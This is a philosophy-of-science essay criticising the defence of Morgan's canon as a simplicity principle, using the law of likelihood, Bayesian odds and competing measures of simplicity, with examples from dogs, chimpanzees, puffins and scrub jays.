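# Criticisms of Morgan's Canon as a Simplicity Principle: Likelihood, Evidence and Language Models

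## What Morgan's canon says and how it became a rule of simplicity

Morgan's canon is a rule in comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published its best-known version in 1894. Under the rule, a psychologist may not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it as well. The usual defence is that lower explanations are simpler. Elliott Sober, Simon Fitzpatrick and other philosophers of science answer that simplicity cannot support a general preference for lower explanations, and that only evidence should decide between the two. The dispute developed over dogs, chimpanzees and honeybees, but researchers now face the same choice when they ask whether the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, show reasoning or a lower process.

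### The dog at the gate

Morgan's example was his fox terrier, Tony. When Tony wanted to go out into the road, he put his head under the latch of the gate, lifted it, and waited for the gate to swing open. An onlooker could easily suppose that Tony had worked out how to get out. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints, Morgan wrote out the thoughts such an onlooker might attribute to Tony, which begin with the question of why the gate stays shut and move on to the latch that holds it. On this explanation, Tony lifts the latch because he has some idea of what it does.

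The other explanation does not assume that Tony had any such idea. He once lifted the latch with his head by accident, and the gate opened. Over many repetitions, he came to connect the movement with getting out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces Morgan's illustration of the accident, a "happy escape" that in time became a habit.

Someone who saw only the finished trick could not choose between the two explanations, because both predict that Tony will lift the latch. Morgan could choose because he had watched Tony learn. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich report in *Building a science of animal minds* that Morgan thought the question might look impossible to decide, but that it became tractable "when we know the whole history of it", and the history pointed to trial and error. Morgan therefore did not need a rule for breaking ties in this case, because the two explanations predict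 different learning histories, and a dog that understood latches would presumably have fumbled less while learning the trick.

### The rule, the rider and the scale

Radick (2000), in *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason*, dates the first statement of the rule to August 1892, at a psychology congress in London. The wording that people usually quote appeared two years later in Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*: "In no case may we interpret an action as the ...". On Radick's account, Morgan first doubted animal reason because animals lack language, but by 1894 he was arguing from the way evolution builds higher faculties out of lower ones.

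By the 1903 edition, Morgan had changed the rule in two ways. He replaced "faculty" with "psychological processes", because "faculty" suggested a mind divided into separate compartments. He also added that a higher explanation of a particular action is still allowed if psychologists already have "independent evidence" that higher processes occur in the animal.

The rider is easy to overlook, but it narrows the rule considerably, to cases where it is still an open question whether the animal has the higher process at all. We don't have to rule out trial and error before crediting a neighbour with understanding a latch, because people have often shown that sort of understanding. Morgan comes close to making this point when he answers the complaint that his canon is ungenerous to animals. He replies that we have good grounds for knowing that either a higher or a lower motive may lie behind a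 neighbour's deed, whereas the psychologist is still trying to find out whether the same is true of animals.

Morgan used "higher" and "lower" for positions on a scale whose main levels were instinct, intelligence and reason. Intelligence meant profiting from experience by association. Reason required the animal to attend to a relation, such as the one between latch and gate, apart from the things related. Morgan drew this distinction to oppose George Romanes, the older naturalist whose collections of animal anecdotes dominated the field, and who had counted all individual learning from experience as reason. Morgan readily agreed that animals reason if "reasoning" means only adapting one's actions in the light of experience, but he doubted that they reason in the stronger sense. When the dog Tony was given a heavy-knobbed stick to fetch, he at first seized it by the middle and carried it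 lopsidedly, but after an hour or two he was gripping it near the knob. Morgan held that sense-experience fully explains the change. In his view, Tony tried various grips and kept the comfortable one without thinking about weight and balance.

Present-day psychologists can use the terms "higher" and "lower" without assuming an evolutionary ladder. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, takes them to mean degrees of cognitive sophistication. Reflexes and basic conditioning are lowest, reasoning from means to ends is higher, and the abilities to think about one's own mental states (metacognition) or those of others (mind-reading) are higher still.

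### Morgan on simplicity

Morgan considered the objection that psychologists who follow his canon ignore the simplest explanation, since it is simpler to suppose that a clever animal reasons than to explain its behaviour by a complex history of associations. He granted that this may seem simpler in many cases, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, scientists do not accept that living things were directly created, or that a sudden rift in the earth's crust formed the canyon of the Colorado, though these explanations are simpler than evolution and long ages of river erosion.

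Morgan also answered that the explanation by reason looks simple only because it assumes a complex mind in the animal, and that assuming such a mind on grounds other than "sound induction" departs from scientific method. He was objecting that nobody had shown the complex mind to be there, and the objection would no longer apply once somebody did. Later readers, if hasty, could mistake this for an argument that the simpler mind should be preferred because it is simpler.

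### The merger with Ockham's razor

Within a few years, other psychologists were presenting the canon as a rule of parsimony, or simplicity, although Morgan had declined to rest it on simplicity. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, finds this change already in Mills in 1899 and Washburn in 1908. Writers were also using "parsimony" interchangeably with Ockham's razor, the maxim of choosing the explanation with the fewest assumptions. E. G. Boring linked the canon, parsimony and Ockham's razor in his 1929 *History of Experimental Psychology* and its 1950 edition, and Thomas has no doubt that the book misled many animal psychologists. Some authors contradicted themselves. In 1928 Adams, an opponent of the canon, called it an adaptation of the general law of parmony, then argued that it had nothing to do with that law and could have the opposite effect. Newbury in 1954 and Gray in 1963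 carefully documented the misreading, but most of the field seems to have overlooked their work.

Thomas suggests that simplicity may have been the opposite of what Morgan intended, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats his intention as still debated. Morgan's text seems to support Thomas. Morgan raises simplicity as an objection to his own rule and answers by denying that simplicity is a mark of truth, so he was not basing the rule on simplicity. But a rule can have a better justification than the one its author gave it, so the simplicity defence still needs an answer on its merits.

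Some writers still treat Morgan's canon and Ockham's razor as the same principle. Fitzpatrick quotes a 2010 comment by van Rooijen on how animals react to pointing, which refers to "the principle of parsimony, also known as Morgan’s Cannon or Ockham’s Razor". Van Rooijen adds that a reaction without insight seems a simpler explanation than a reaction with it, but the passage gives no measure of simplicity.

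### Four rules under one name

Whether simplicity can justify the canon depends on which canon one has in mind, and Fitzpatrick finds four in the literature.

The Prohibitive Canon, the behaviourists' version, rules out all mental explanations of animal behaviour. Here "higher" means cognitive and "lower" means non-cognitive. Fitzpatrick's example is a 1943 textbook by Griffith, in which the experimenter explains behaviour by the observable situation, the behaviour itself and the underlying bodily mechanisms, without referring to the mind. This version is the furthest from Morgan's words, since he allowed higher explanations where the evidence supports them.

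Under the Conservative Canon, a psychologist who finds that a higher and a lower explanation both fit the data accepts the lower one by default, at least for now. In a typical statement from 2006, Wasserman and Zentall wrote that without clear evidence of a more complex process, the canon "obliges us to assume" that the animal did not use one, and that we must conclude that simpler learning can account for what it learned. Fitzpatrick suspects that many who write this way do not follow the rule in practice, but he thinks Peter Carruthers does. In 2008 Carruthers argued that simpler processes could explain the experiments that seemed to show metacognition in animals, and he provisionally concluded that the animals lack it.

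The Restraining Canon is weaker. A psychologist must not accept the higher explanation while a lower one is available, but need not accept the lower one either. Manning and Dawkins, for example, wrote in their 1998 textbook on animal behaviour that we should not credit honeybees with certain capacities "before eliminating every other possibility". That statement doesn't commit them to a view of what does happen in the bee.

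Fitzpatrick has not seen the last version, the Cautionary Canon, in print as an explicit principle. Lecturers give it to students as a warning, usually with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners. It contains no rule for choosing between explanations.

Suppose the passer-by at Tony's gate has to write up what the trick shows. A follower of the Prohibitive Canon does not mention what Tony understood or wanted. A follower of the Conservative Canon writes that Tony learned by trial and error. A follower of the Restraining Canon writes only that nobody has yet shown that Tony understands latches. A follower of the Cautionary Canon could write any of these, but would first think about how people get such cases wrong.

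Morgan moved between restraint and the stronger, conservative rule. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich collect passages in which he says only that the canon forbids assuming a higher faculty "without further warrant". In another passage, about a dog that might seem to have perceived the relation between an arc and its chord, he writes that the canon makes it "imperative" to accept the lower interpretation. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich think readers have put too much emphasis on the canon as a way to choose between explanations, and that Morgan chiefly wanted people to run experiments and observe behaviour as it develops.

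The simplicity defence is aimed at the Conservative Canon. Only that version turns an undecided case into a positive verdict for the lower explanation, so its supporters owe a reason to believe the lower explanation, and simplicity is supposed to be the reason. Spelled out, the argument has two premises:

1. Other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler explanation.
2. Lower explanations are simpler than higher ones.

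If both held in general, the Conservative Canon would follow as a special case of Ockham's razor. The same argument would support the Restraining Canon, because a reason to accept the lower explanation is also a reason not to accept the higher one, and some of its advocates speak of "simpler mechanisms". But they don't need this argument, because their main one is that people are too ready to see human-like minds in animals, which is a claim about the observer's bias. The Prohibitive Canon rests on the claim that science cannot study animal minds at all, and a preference for simplicity does not amount to a ban. Fitzpatrick rejects all four versions in favour of a symmetrical rule he calls Evidentialism, under which neither kind of explanation should be preferred without evidence that favours it.

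### What researchers make of it

Many animal cognition researchers still consider the canon important. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) surveyed authors from six animal cognition journals. They invited 1,001 and 210 completed the survey, a response rate of 21.6%. Respondents read the canon in its later wording, without the rider about independent evidence, and rated the statement that it "is important to use when interpreting the results of animal cognition research". Of the 210, 38.6% agreed somewhat and 31.9% agreed strongly, a total of just over 70%.

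The figure shows goodwill towards the canon more than agreement on a rule. About four in five of the researchers who received the invitation did not complete the survey, and those who did could mean different things by "important". A lecturer who uses the canon to warn students about Clever Hans and a psychologist who favours the lower explanation in every unclear case could both give that answer. The written comments also suggest that respondents saw the canon differently. Farrar and colleagues counted 30 that stressed parsimony in interpreting data and 16 that qualified or criticised the canon. One respondent thought that it "often leads to more bias rather than less". Another valued it as a philosophical tool but found that it often conflicts with a different kind of simplicity, that of parsimony arguments from the evolutionary tree.

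*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about what the canon means to them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws on it for the claim that most people now read the canon as a parsimony principle, and adds that this agreement hides a deeper disagreement about what counts as simple. It also reports that the scientists do not appear to think the canon draws a line between associative learning and cognition, which fits poorly with much of the published debate. In the story of Tony, that line separates lower from higher. If working psychologists do not draw it there, they can all agree that the lower explanation should be preferred and still disagree about which explanation is lower.

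*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, takes the survey to show that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. That may well be true, but the commentary also calls the survey a first empirical look at the matter, so the comparison with the past presumably rests on what earlier authors published.

None of this helps settle whether the preference for lower processes is sound. The passer-by has seen Tony open the gate only once and doesn't know how he learned to do it. Both understanding and trial and error would produce the same behaviour. Does the fact that trial and error is the lower process give the passer-by any reason to believe that Tony learned that way?

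## How the law of likelihood compares a higher and a lower explanation

The passer-by at Tony's gate has one observation and two explanations of it. To decide whether an observation gives any reason to prefer one explanation to another, Sober uses the law of likelihood, a rule that the philosopher Ian Hacking named in 1965. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, states it as follows: evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 precisely when

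Pr(E|H1) > Pr(E|H2).

The likelihood of H1, written Pr(E|H1), is the probability of the evidence E if H1 is true. The likelihood ratio, Pr(E|H1) divided by Pr(E|H2), measures how strongly E favours H1 over H2. If the ratio is 1, E favours neither hypothesis. In *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, Tokhadze (2022) follows the statistician Richard Royall in using a cut-off for strong evidence, a ratio of 8, but admits that any such number is arbitrary.

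### Likelihood and probability

In ordinary English, the likelihood of a hypothesis means its probability, so the technical term can be confusing. Sober (2015) separates the two with an example in *The probabilistic turn*, a chapter of his book *Ockham's Razors*. You hear a noise in the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, a noise would be very probable, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood. But it is still very improbable that there are gremlins in the attic.

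Bayes's theorem connects the two quantities. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H2. They are Pr(H1) / Pr(H2) before the evidence is taken into account and Pr(H1|E) / Pr(H2|E) afterwards. Pr(H1) and Pr(H2) are called the prior probabilities. The theorem follows from the axioms of probability, and nobody disputes it. The law of likelihood does not follow from the axioms, as Sober points out, because they contain no notion of favouring. He recommends treating the law as a stipulation. To say that E "favours" H1 over H2 is to say that the likelihood ratio, Pr(E|H1) / Pr(E|H2), is greater than 1. On a Bayesian view, new evidence can change the odds only through this ratio.

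Royall distinguished three questions that people tend to confuse: what the evidence supports, what one should believe, and what one should do. The law of likelihood can be used to answer only the first. Tokhadze illustrates the distinction with a patient, Eve, who tests positive for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 19, so the result strongly favours the hypothesis that Eve is ill. But if only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, the odds formula gives her roughly a 1 in 500 chance of having it, and her doctor should not believe that she does. The doctor might still prescribe the usual medicine if it is harmless, but not if it could hurt a healthy person.

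### Tony's latch in numbers

Suppose someone watches Tony from the first day and sees slow, uneven improvement over many trials. If Tony is learning by trial and error, this record is fairly probable, say 0.6. A dog that understood the latch might also improve this slowly, perhaps because he was clumsy or easily distracted, but that would be improbable, say 0.05. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for Tony. With them, the record favours the lower explanation by 0.6 to 0.05, or 12 to 1.

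Now suppose Tony's owner fits a different kind of latch, and Tony opens it on the first try. A dog with only a habit of lifting the old latch would rarely manage that, say with a probability of 0.02, while a dog that understood latches might well manage it, say with a probability of 0.5. Tony's success therefore favours the higher explanation by 25 to 1.

Trial and error is the lower process in both comparisons, but it has the higher likelihood in one and the lower likelihood in the other. Neither calculation uses a measure of simplicity. Sober identifies assumptions under which a simpler explanation, by one common cause, has a higher likelihood than an explanation by separate causes, but he also describes assumptions that give the opposite result. Any advantage the simpler hypothesis has therefore comes from facts about the case.

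Trial and error can explain what Tony did at the new latch, since one dog in fifty that learns this way would do the same by luck. The best-known wording of Morgan's canon forbids the higher interpretation whenever an action "can be interpreted" as the outcome of a lower process. Taken literally, it forbids the higher interpretation here, even though the evidence favours that interpretation by 25 to 1. But a process can be capable of producing a behaviour without making it probable, and this applies to higher processes too. A dog with understanding might still fumble for weeks, but that possibility does little to support the higher explanation when the record shows slow learning. Read charitably, Morgan means that the lower explanation must account for the behaviour as well as the higher one does. The canon then makes a difference only where the likelihoods are equal, since otherwise the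 evidence already favours one side.

If Tony learned the first latch slowly and then opened the second at once, the likelihood ratios multiply, provided that the two observations are independent given either explanation. Trial and error has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, and understanding has 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the whole record favours understanding only weakly, by about 2 to 1. But a third explanation, that Tony learned the first latch by trial and error and came to understand latches along the way, has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, far above the other two. The law of likelihood compares only the explanations that somebody has proposed, so the better of two may still be a poor one.

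### When the likelihoods are equal

The passer-by has seen only the dog opening a familiar gate, not the slow learning or the new latch. A dog with a well-practised habit and a dog that understands latches would both open a familiar gate nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. By the odds formula, seeing the trick leaves the odds between the two explanations almost unchanged. Any preference for the lower explanation must therefore be based on something other than the trick.

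In *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober (1990) examined a preference of this kind in evolutionary biology. George C. Williams had used Morgan's rule in 1966 to argue against the idea that some traits evolved for the good of the group. When wolves attack musk oxen, the adult males form a ring with the females and young inside. This looks like a group adaptation because the males protect unrelated animals. Williams proposed instead that each animal does what is best for itself. On his account, given the wolves' size, a large ox does better to stand its ground and a small one to run, and the ring is a by-product. He preferred this account because he considered it more parsimonious, meaning that it placed the adaptation at a lower level of organisation.

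Sober argues that if both hypotheses would explain the ring equally well, they have the same likelihood, and only a difference in prior probability could make one more plausible. Williams did not say why there should be such a difference, though Sober thinks there is a respectable reason. Sober has since become more sympathetic to Morgan as well. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend Morgan's own argument for the canon, which philosophers had generally thought fatally flawed. So a critic of the simplicity defence can consistently hold that there are other reasons for favouring lower processes.

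A preference for the lower explanation might also come from the statistical theory of model selection, or from Royall's third question. A psychologist who thinks it worse to credit a dog with too much than with too little may decline to publish the higher explanation. That could be a sensible policy, but it doesn't make the trial-and-error explanation any more probable.

The passer-by could also look for an observation about which the explanations make different predictions. Sober does this when he asks whether chimpanzees are mind-readers or respond only to outward behaviour. If researchers record only how often one kind of stimulus leads to one kind of response, their data cannot distinguish between the causal models he considers for the two possibilities. He therefore combined two experiments that Melis and colleagues had published in 2006 into one with two kinds of response. This allowed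 him to formulate a mind-reading hypothesis and a behaviour-reading hypothesis that predict different frequencies.

### What a hypothesis about a mind must add

Sober had to write the two hypotheses as causal models before he could compare their predictions. The claim that Tony understands latches does not by itself fix the probability of anything Tony does. To predict his behavior, we also need assumptions about whether he wants to go out, notices the latch and can reach it. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions.

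Titelbaum (2024) describes two ways in which the content of a hypothesis can settle a likelihood. If the hypothesis logically entails that the result will or will not occur, the likelihood is 1 or 0 respectively. If it assigns the result a chance in between, the likelihood equals that chance. In Tokhadze's example, if 25% of philosophy undergraduates are introverts, the probability that a randomly chosen one is an introvert is 0.25. People can agree on this likelihood even if they disagree about whether the 25% figure is true. The example still relies on the auxiliary assumption that the student was chosen at random, and hypotheses about minds usually need many more such assumptions.

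Some of these assumptions can be false without changing the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose Tony wants to go out on only half the occasions when he meets the new latch, whether or not he understands latches. Both likelihoods then fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.01, and their ratio is still 25.

An assumption that affects only one of the explanations can greatly change the result. If the new latch looks and moves much like the old one, a dog with a mere habit would often lift it too, say with a probability of 0.4. The ratio then drops from 25 to 1.25, and Tony's success is hardly evidence of understanding. Two psychologists might agree about what Tony did but disagree about what it supports, because they make different assumptions about how far a dog's habits carry over from one latch to another. They can settle that by training other dogs by rote on the first latch and counting how many open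 the second.

No such experiment could test the hypothesis that "it is all association", because the hypothesis is too vague to have a likelihood. It doesn't specify which associations Tony formed, over how many trials, or how far they extend to new objects. Depending on these details, success at a new latch could be nearly certain or nearly impossible. If a psychologist supplies them only after seeing what Tony did, no result could have counted against the hypothesis. "The dog is clever" has the same problem, so this objection favors neither explanation.

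Neuroscientists face a related problem. Tokhadze quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who observes that they often have no idea how probable a pattern of brain activity would be if the psychological process they are looking for were absent. They might find the pattern where they expected it and still not know whether it favours their hypothesis.

Researchers can sometimes apply the law without exact numbers, since it requires only that one likelihood be greater than the other. Huang applies it to historical linguistics, where scholars reconstruct the sounds of earlier languages, and argues that it suits settings where likelihoods can be compared only imprecisely. Comparative psychologists are presumably in a similar position. They may be confident that a rote-trained dog would open the new latch less often than one that understood how latches work, but unable to say how much less often.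 They would then know which explanation Tony's success favours, but not how strongly.

### Hypotheses made to fit the data

A problem with the law is that it can favor hypotheses that people write after seeing the data. The hypothesis that Tony was bound to fumble exactly as he did on every trial until he got the trick right has a likelihood of 1, higher than either trial and error or understanding. Critics of likelihood methods know this objection well, and the title of *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) includes some of the names for such a hypothesis.

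Tokhadze gives a version with a machine that holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9. The machine may work at random, with an even chance of selecting each ticket, or it may follow a fixed rule and select the same set every time. On the first run it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of exactly this set is 1 in 1,024 if the machine works at random, and 1 if its rule is to select these four tickets. The likelihood ratio favours this tailored rule by 1,024 to 1, but nobody should believe the rule on that basis, because some fixed rule would have fitted any set the machine selected.

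Likelihoodists, who hold that evidence bears on hypotheses only through a comparison of their likelihoods, accept the ratio and deny that it is absurd. Sober illustrates their reply with a pack of cards. Drawing an ace as your first card favours the hypothesis that every card is an ace over the hypothesis that the pack is normal, by 13 to 1. You doubt that every card is an ace because of what you already knew about packs of cards, and the law is supposed to isolate what the new card adds.

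Bayesians, who assign probabilities to the hypotheses themselves, can put numbers on that earlier knowledge. There are 1,024 possible fixed rules, one for each set of tickets. If a random machine and a rule-following one start out equally probable, and the rules are equally probable too, the rule for 0, 4, 6 and 8 starts out 1,024 times less probable than random selection. The likelihood ratio favors the rule by the same factor, so the two end up equally probable. We therefore learn from the first run which rule the machine follows if it follows one, but the odds between a rule and chance don't change.

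A second run is more useful, because a different selection would refute the tailored rule. If the machine selects the same set again, the two runs together favour the rule by about a million to one. Anyone who claims that Tony was bound to fumble as he did should likewise have to predict what he is bound to do at the next latch.

Frequentists, who assess hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, object instead that the law ignores how often a likelihood ratio would mislead. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes Pearson and Neyman, who wrote in 1930 that to tell a small likelihood ratio from a large one, we must know how often such values appear when the hypothesis under test is true. Whatever a random ticket machine produces, some rule tailored to its output will have a ratio of 1,024. At the new latch, where the observer chose both explanations beforehand, only one trial-and-error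 dog in fifty would produce the misleading ratio of 25. A strict likelihoodist can't appeal to this difference, because it concerns results that could have occurred but didn't.

That seems a real drawback. An experimenter might test fifty dogs and write up only the one that succeeded. The likelihoods for that dog would be correct, but readers would need to know about the other forty-nine. Likelihoodists can rightly answer that the failures are evidence too and belong in the comparison, but readers can include the failures only if the experimenter reports them.

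### Why "some lower process" has no single likelihood

Trial and error at a latch is a fairly specific hypothesis, whereas Morgan's canon concerns lower processes in general. Sober explains the difficulty with the bending of light that Arthur Eddington observed during a solar eclipse. Physicists can work out how probable the observations were if general relativity is true, and how probable they were if Newton's physics is true. They can't do the same for the hypothesis that general relativity is false, because it covers every alternative, including theories that nobody has thought of. Its likelihood is an average over all the alternatives A1, A2 and so on, weighted by how probable each would be if general relativity (H) were false:

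Pr(E|not-H) = Pr(E|A1) × Pr(A1|not-H) + Pr(E|A2) × Pr(A2|not-H) + …

Philosophers call this sort of hypothesis a catchall. The hypothesis that Tony opened the new latch by some lower process is a small catchall. Suppose it covers only a narrow habit, with a likelihood of 0.02, and a broader habit that carries over to new latches, with a likelihood of 0.4. If the narrow habit is nine times as probable as the broader one, the catchall's average likelihood is 0.058, and Tony's success favours understanding by almost 9 to 1. If the broader habit is nine times as probable, the average is 0.362, and the ratio falls to less than 1.4 to 1.

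Bayesians are willing to supply the weights, but likelihoodists do so only when data support them, and would otherwise compare understanding with each habit separately. Under either approach, the law of likelihood alone gives no general verdict for or against lower processes.

### From evidence to belief

Bayesians and likelihoodists disagree on Royall's second question, what to believe. Gandenberger (2016), in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, argues that likelihoods without prior probabilities offer no good way to guide belief or action. As Tokhadze reconstructs the argument, likelihoodists need a likelihood ratio, however large, at which a rational person starts to believe the favoured hypothesis. But a tailored rule will pass any threshold they name if there are enough tickets in the machine. Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary from case to case. This avoids the counterexample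 but, as Tokhadze concedes, gives no guidance by itself.

Sober's advice, in a 2008 book that Tokhadze quotes, is to use prior probabilities where there is empirical support for them, as there is for the rate of a disease, and otherwise to "change the subject" from belief to evidence. In *The probabilistic turn* he suggests that Bayesianism suits individuals who must decide how confident to be, while likelihoodism suits public science, where people with different starting points need something they can agree on. Suppose that one psychologist thought understanding as probable as trial and error before Tony met the new latch, and another thought it 100 times less probable. They can still agree that his success favours understanding over trial and error by 25 to 1. If those are the only two possibilities, the first should now give understanding a probability of about 0.96, and the second 0.2.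 Their agreement about the evidence is useful, but it does not settle how confident anyone else should be that Tony understood the latch.

Tokhadze looks for a middle way. To judge which of two hypotheses is more probable, we need only a rough estimate of the ratio of their prior probabilities, not the priors themselves. After the new latch, understanding is the more probable explanation unless trial and error started out at least 25 times as probable. Tokhadze thinks scientists can often estimate such ratios without relying on personal opinion, by comparing the hypotheses on criteria such as predictive accuracy, explanatory scope and simplicity.

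Since simplicity is on that list, defenders of the canon could accept everything the law of likelihood implies about Tony and still say that trial and error starts out more probable because it is simpler. They would then need to explain how to measure simplicity and show that trial and error is simpler on that measure.

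## Why different measures of simplicity give opposite verdicts

A chimpanzee's infant screams, and she picks it up and holds it until it calms down. She may do this because she feels empathy for the infant (the higher explanation), or because she has learned by trial and error that holding an infant stops the noise (the lower one). A psychologist who wants to choose the simpler explanation must first decide what to count. The table shows which explanation is simpler by each of five measures.

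| Measure of simplicity | Simpler explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest kinds of process | Trial and error | She can learn by trial and error anyway, so empathy would be an extra process |
| Least sophisticated process | Trial and error | She need not register what the infant feels |
| Fewest assumptions about past experience | Empathy | Trial and error requires a history of holding infants that then went quiet |
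| Fewest evolutionary changes | Empathy | Empathy could have evolved once, in an ancestor of both humans and chimpanzees |
| Same explanation for humans and animals | Empathy | Humans comfort their young out of empathy |

Morgan's canon ranks explanations by the sophistication of the process they propose. Fitzpatrick points out that this is only one way to measure simplicity, and that many others conflict with it. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (Voudouris 2026) lists nine definitions that comparative psychologists have used. Five correspond roughly to the rows of the table. Under the other four, a process is simpler if it evolved earlier, occurs in more species, uses less energy or needs less computation. Statisticians also count a model's adjustable parameters, but Sober observes in *Parsimony and models of animal minds* that the canon expresses a preference about kinds of parameters.

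In associative learning, an animal comes to connect events or actions that go together. Many psychologists think this kind of learning is widespread among animals, which makes it simple on one of these measures. But it often takes a lot of experience to produce a given behaviour, which makes it complex on another. Mind-reading is presumably rarer, but an animal that had it might need far less training.

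Some writers combine several measures of simplicity in one principle. Epstein (1984), in *The Principle of Parsimony and Some Applications in Psychology*, recommends the theory that is briefer, makes assumptions we can easily do without, refers to observables and has the greatest generality. He thinks psychologists often violate this principle when they attribute complex behaviour to cognitive processes. But one theory can do better on some of these criteria while its rival does better on others. The trial-and-error explanation refers to things an observer can see, such as the holding and the silence that follows. If chimpanzees also share food and defend one another out of empathy, the empathy explanation is more general. Epstein's principle doesn't rank the four criteria.

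The entries in the table also depend on facts about the case. If the chimpanzee has already raised several infants, she has had plenty of chances to learn, so the trial-and-error explanation needs no extra assumption about her past. The last row assumes that empathy explains what humans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who points to research that finds an unexpected role for "simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes" in human behaviour. If human parents pick up a crying baby mainly to stop the noise, the explanation that covers both species would be the lower one.

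### Puffins with sticks

Researchers have disagreed in this way about puffins. In 2020, Fayet, Hansen and Biro described two Atlantic puffins, one seen in Wales and the other in Iceland four years later, that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, and argued that the birds were using the sticks as tools. Voudouris describes the replies, several of which appealed to simplicity. Farrar proposed that a puffin had been playing with a stick and had scratched itself by accident, since other water birds, such as herons and cormorants, play with objects. Auersperg and colleagues suggested that the puffins had picked up the sticks for their nests, and published photographs of puffins carrying sticks in the nesting season.

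Nest-building can also support the opposite conclusion. Von Bayern and colleagues remarked that a bird needs fine motor control to build a nest, and some understanding of what its materials are good for. A puffin with these abilities may need nothing new to scratch itself with a stick, so tool use is arguably as simple an explanation as accidental scratching if we judge simplicity by whether an explanation adds to the abilities puffins already have. Accidental scratching is simpler if the simpler process is the one more birds have, because many birds scratch themselves and few use tools.

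Farrar also made an observation that does not depend on any measure of simplicity. Both puffins were scratching parts of the body they could easily reach, whereas other animals use tools for places such as the back. A stick could accidentally touch any part of the body, but a bird has less reason to use a tool where it can easily scratch with its beak. This somewhat supports the explanation that the scratching was an accident, though two sightings are very little evidence.

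### How many processes are there?

The number of processes seems the closest of the five measures to Ockham's razor, but researchers can count processes in different ways. In 2023, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (whose work Voudouris describes) published two computer models of how birds in the crow family store food. In one of the experiments the models were meant to explain, scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places and then ate their fill of one of the two. Afterwards, the jays searched mainly where they had hidden the other food, even when the experimenters had secretly removed it.

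Both models have a module for hunger and a module that links foods to hiding places. They differ in a third module, which controls where the bird hides food. In the replay model, the bird keeps a list of memories of earlier retrievals and compares its present situation with them. In the other model, the bird becomes more inclined to reuse a site after finding food there and less inclined after finding it empty, but it doesn't recall either event. Both models could account for the results of 28 experiments.

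Brea and colleagues describe the model without replay as "simple associative learning". If we count modules, however, each model has three. The replay model has more processes only if we count replaying past events as a separate process from ordinary information storage.

In 2014, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich, writing as Irina Meketa, criticised what she called the principle of cognitive simplicity, which takes as the default hypothesis the simplest set of cognitive processes that fits the animal's behaviour. She argued that psychologists don't have a clear enough idea of where one cognitive process ends and another begins to apply the principle.

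Meketa also argued that none of the available arguments justifies a general preference for simpler processes. One of these arguments is that evolution builds new systems on top of old ones, so processes that evolved recently are more complex. She replied that this oversimplifies evolution, because separate lineages can evolve the same capacity independently. Lineages can also lose capacities, and Voudouris gives the example of the flightless cormorant, whose ancestors could fly. Another argument is that associative learning is widespread, but it may look widespread partly because researchers attribute undecided cases to it.

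These objections apply even when the measures agree. Voudouris thinks the model without replay is simpler on most of his nine definitions. That is a good reason to believe that jays work without replay only if models that are simpler on those definitions are more likely to be true, and the objections give us reason to doubt that they are.

### What an appeal to simplicity stands for

In *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober argues that whether a simpler explanation is more likely to be true depends on the subject. Bayes's theorem includes a hypothesis's likelihood and its prior probability, but it has no separate term for simplicity. Simplicity can therefore make a hypothesis more plausible only through one of these two, and whether it does depends on background assumptions about the subject. Sober accepts that scientists sometimes appeal to simplicity legitimately, but he thinks these assumptions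 give such appeals their force, and that philosophers are wrong to look for one principle of simplicity that covers every science.

One of his examples concerns likelihoods. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees often prefer the tree that requires the fewest changes, a rule called cladistic parsimony. Sparrows and pigeons have wings, iguanas don't, and the common ancestor of all three is assumed to have had none. A single change could produce this pattern if sparrows and pigeons are each other's closest relatives, but it takes at least two if sparrows are closer to iguanas.

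Whether a tree with fewer changes is better supported depends on how probable changes are. Suppose wings have a probability of 0.1 of appearing or disappearing along each branch. The pattern then has a probability of 0.081 on the first tree and 0.009 on the second, so it favours the first by 9 to 1. If the probability of a change is 0.5 instead, the pattern has a probability of 0.125 on both trees and favours neither, although the first still requires one change and the second two. Sober adds that the less parsimonious tree can have the higher likelihood if changes are much more probable on some branches than on others.

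His other example is George C. Williams's argument about the musk oxen, where the good reason for preferring the lower-level explanation concerns prior probabilities. A trait that helps the group but harms the individual tends to disappear within each group, because members without it leave more offspring. It can persist only if groups differ enough, and groups in which it is common survive better and found new groups quickly enough to offset this loss. In the decade after Williams's book, biologists who modelled this process found that it works only in a narrow range of conditions. If those conditions are rare in nature, an explanation by group selection has a low prior probability.

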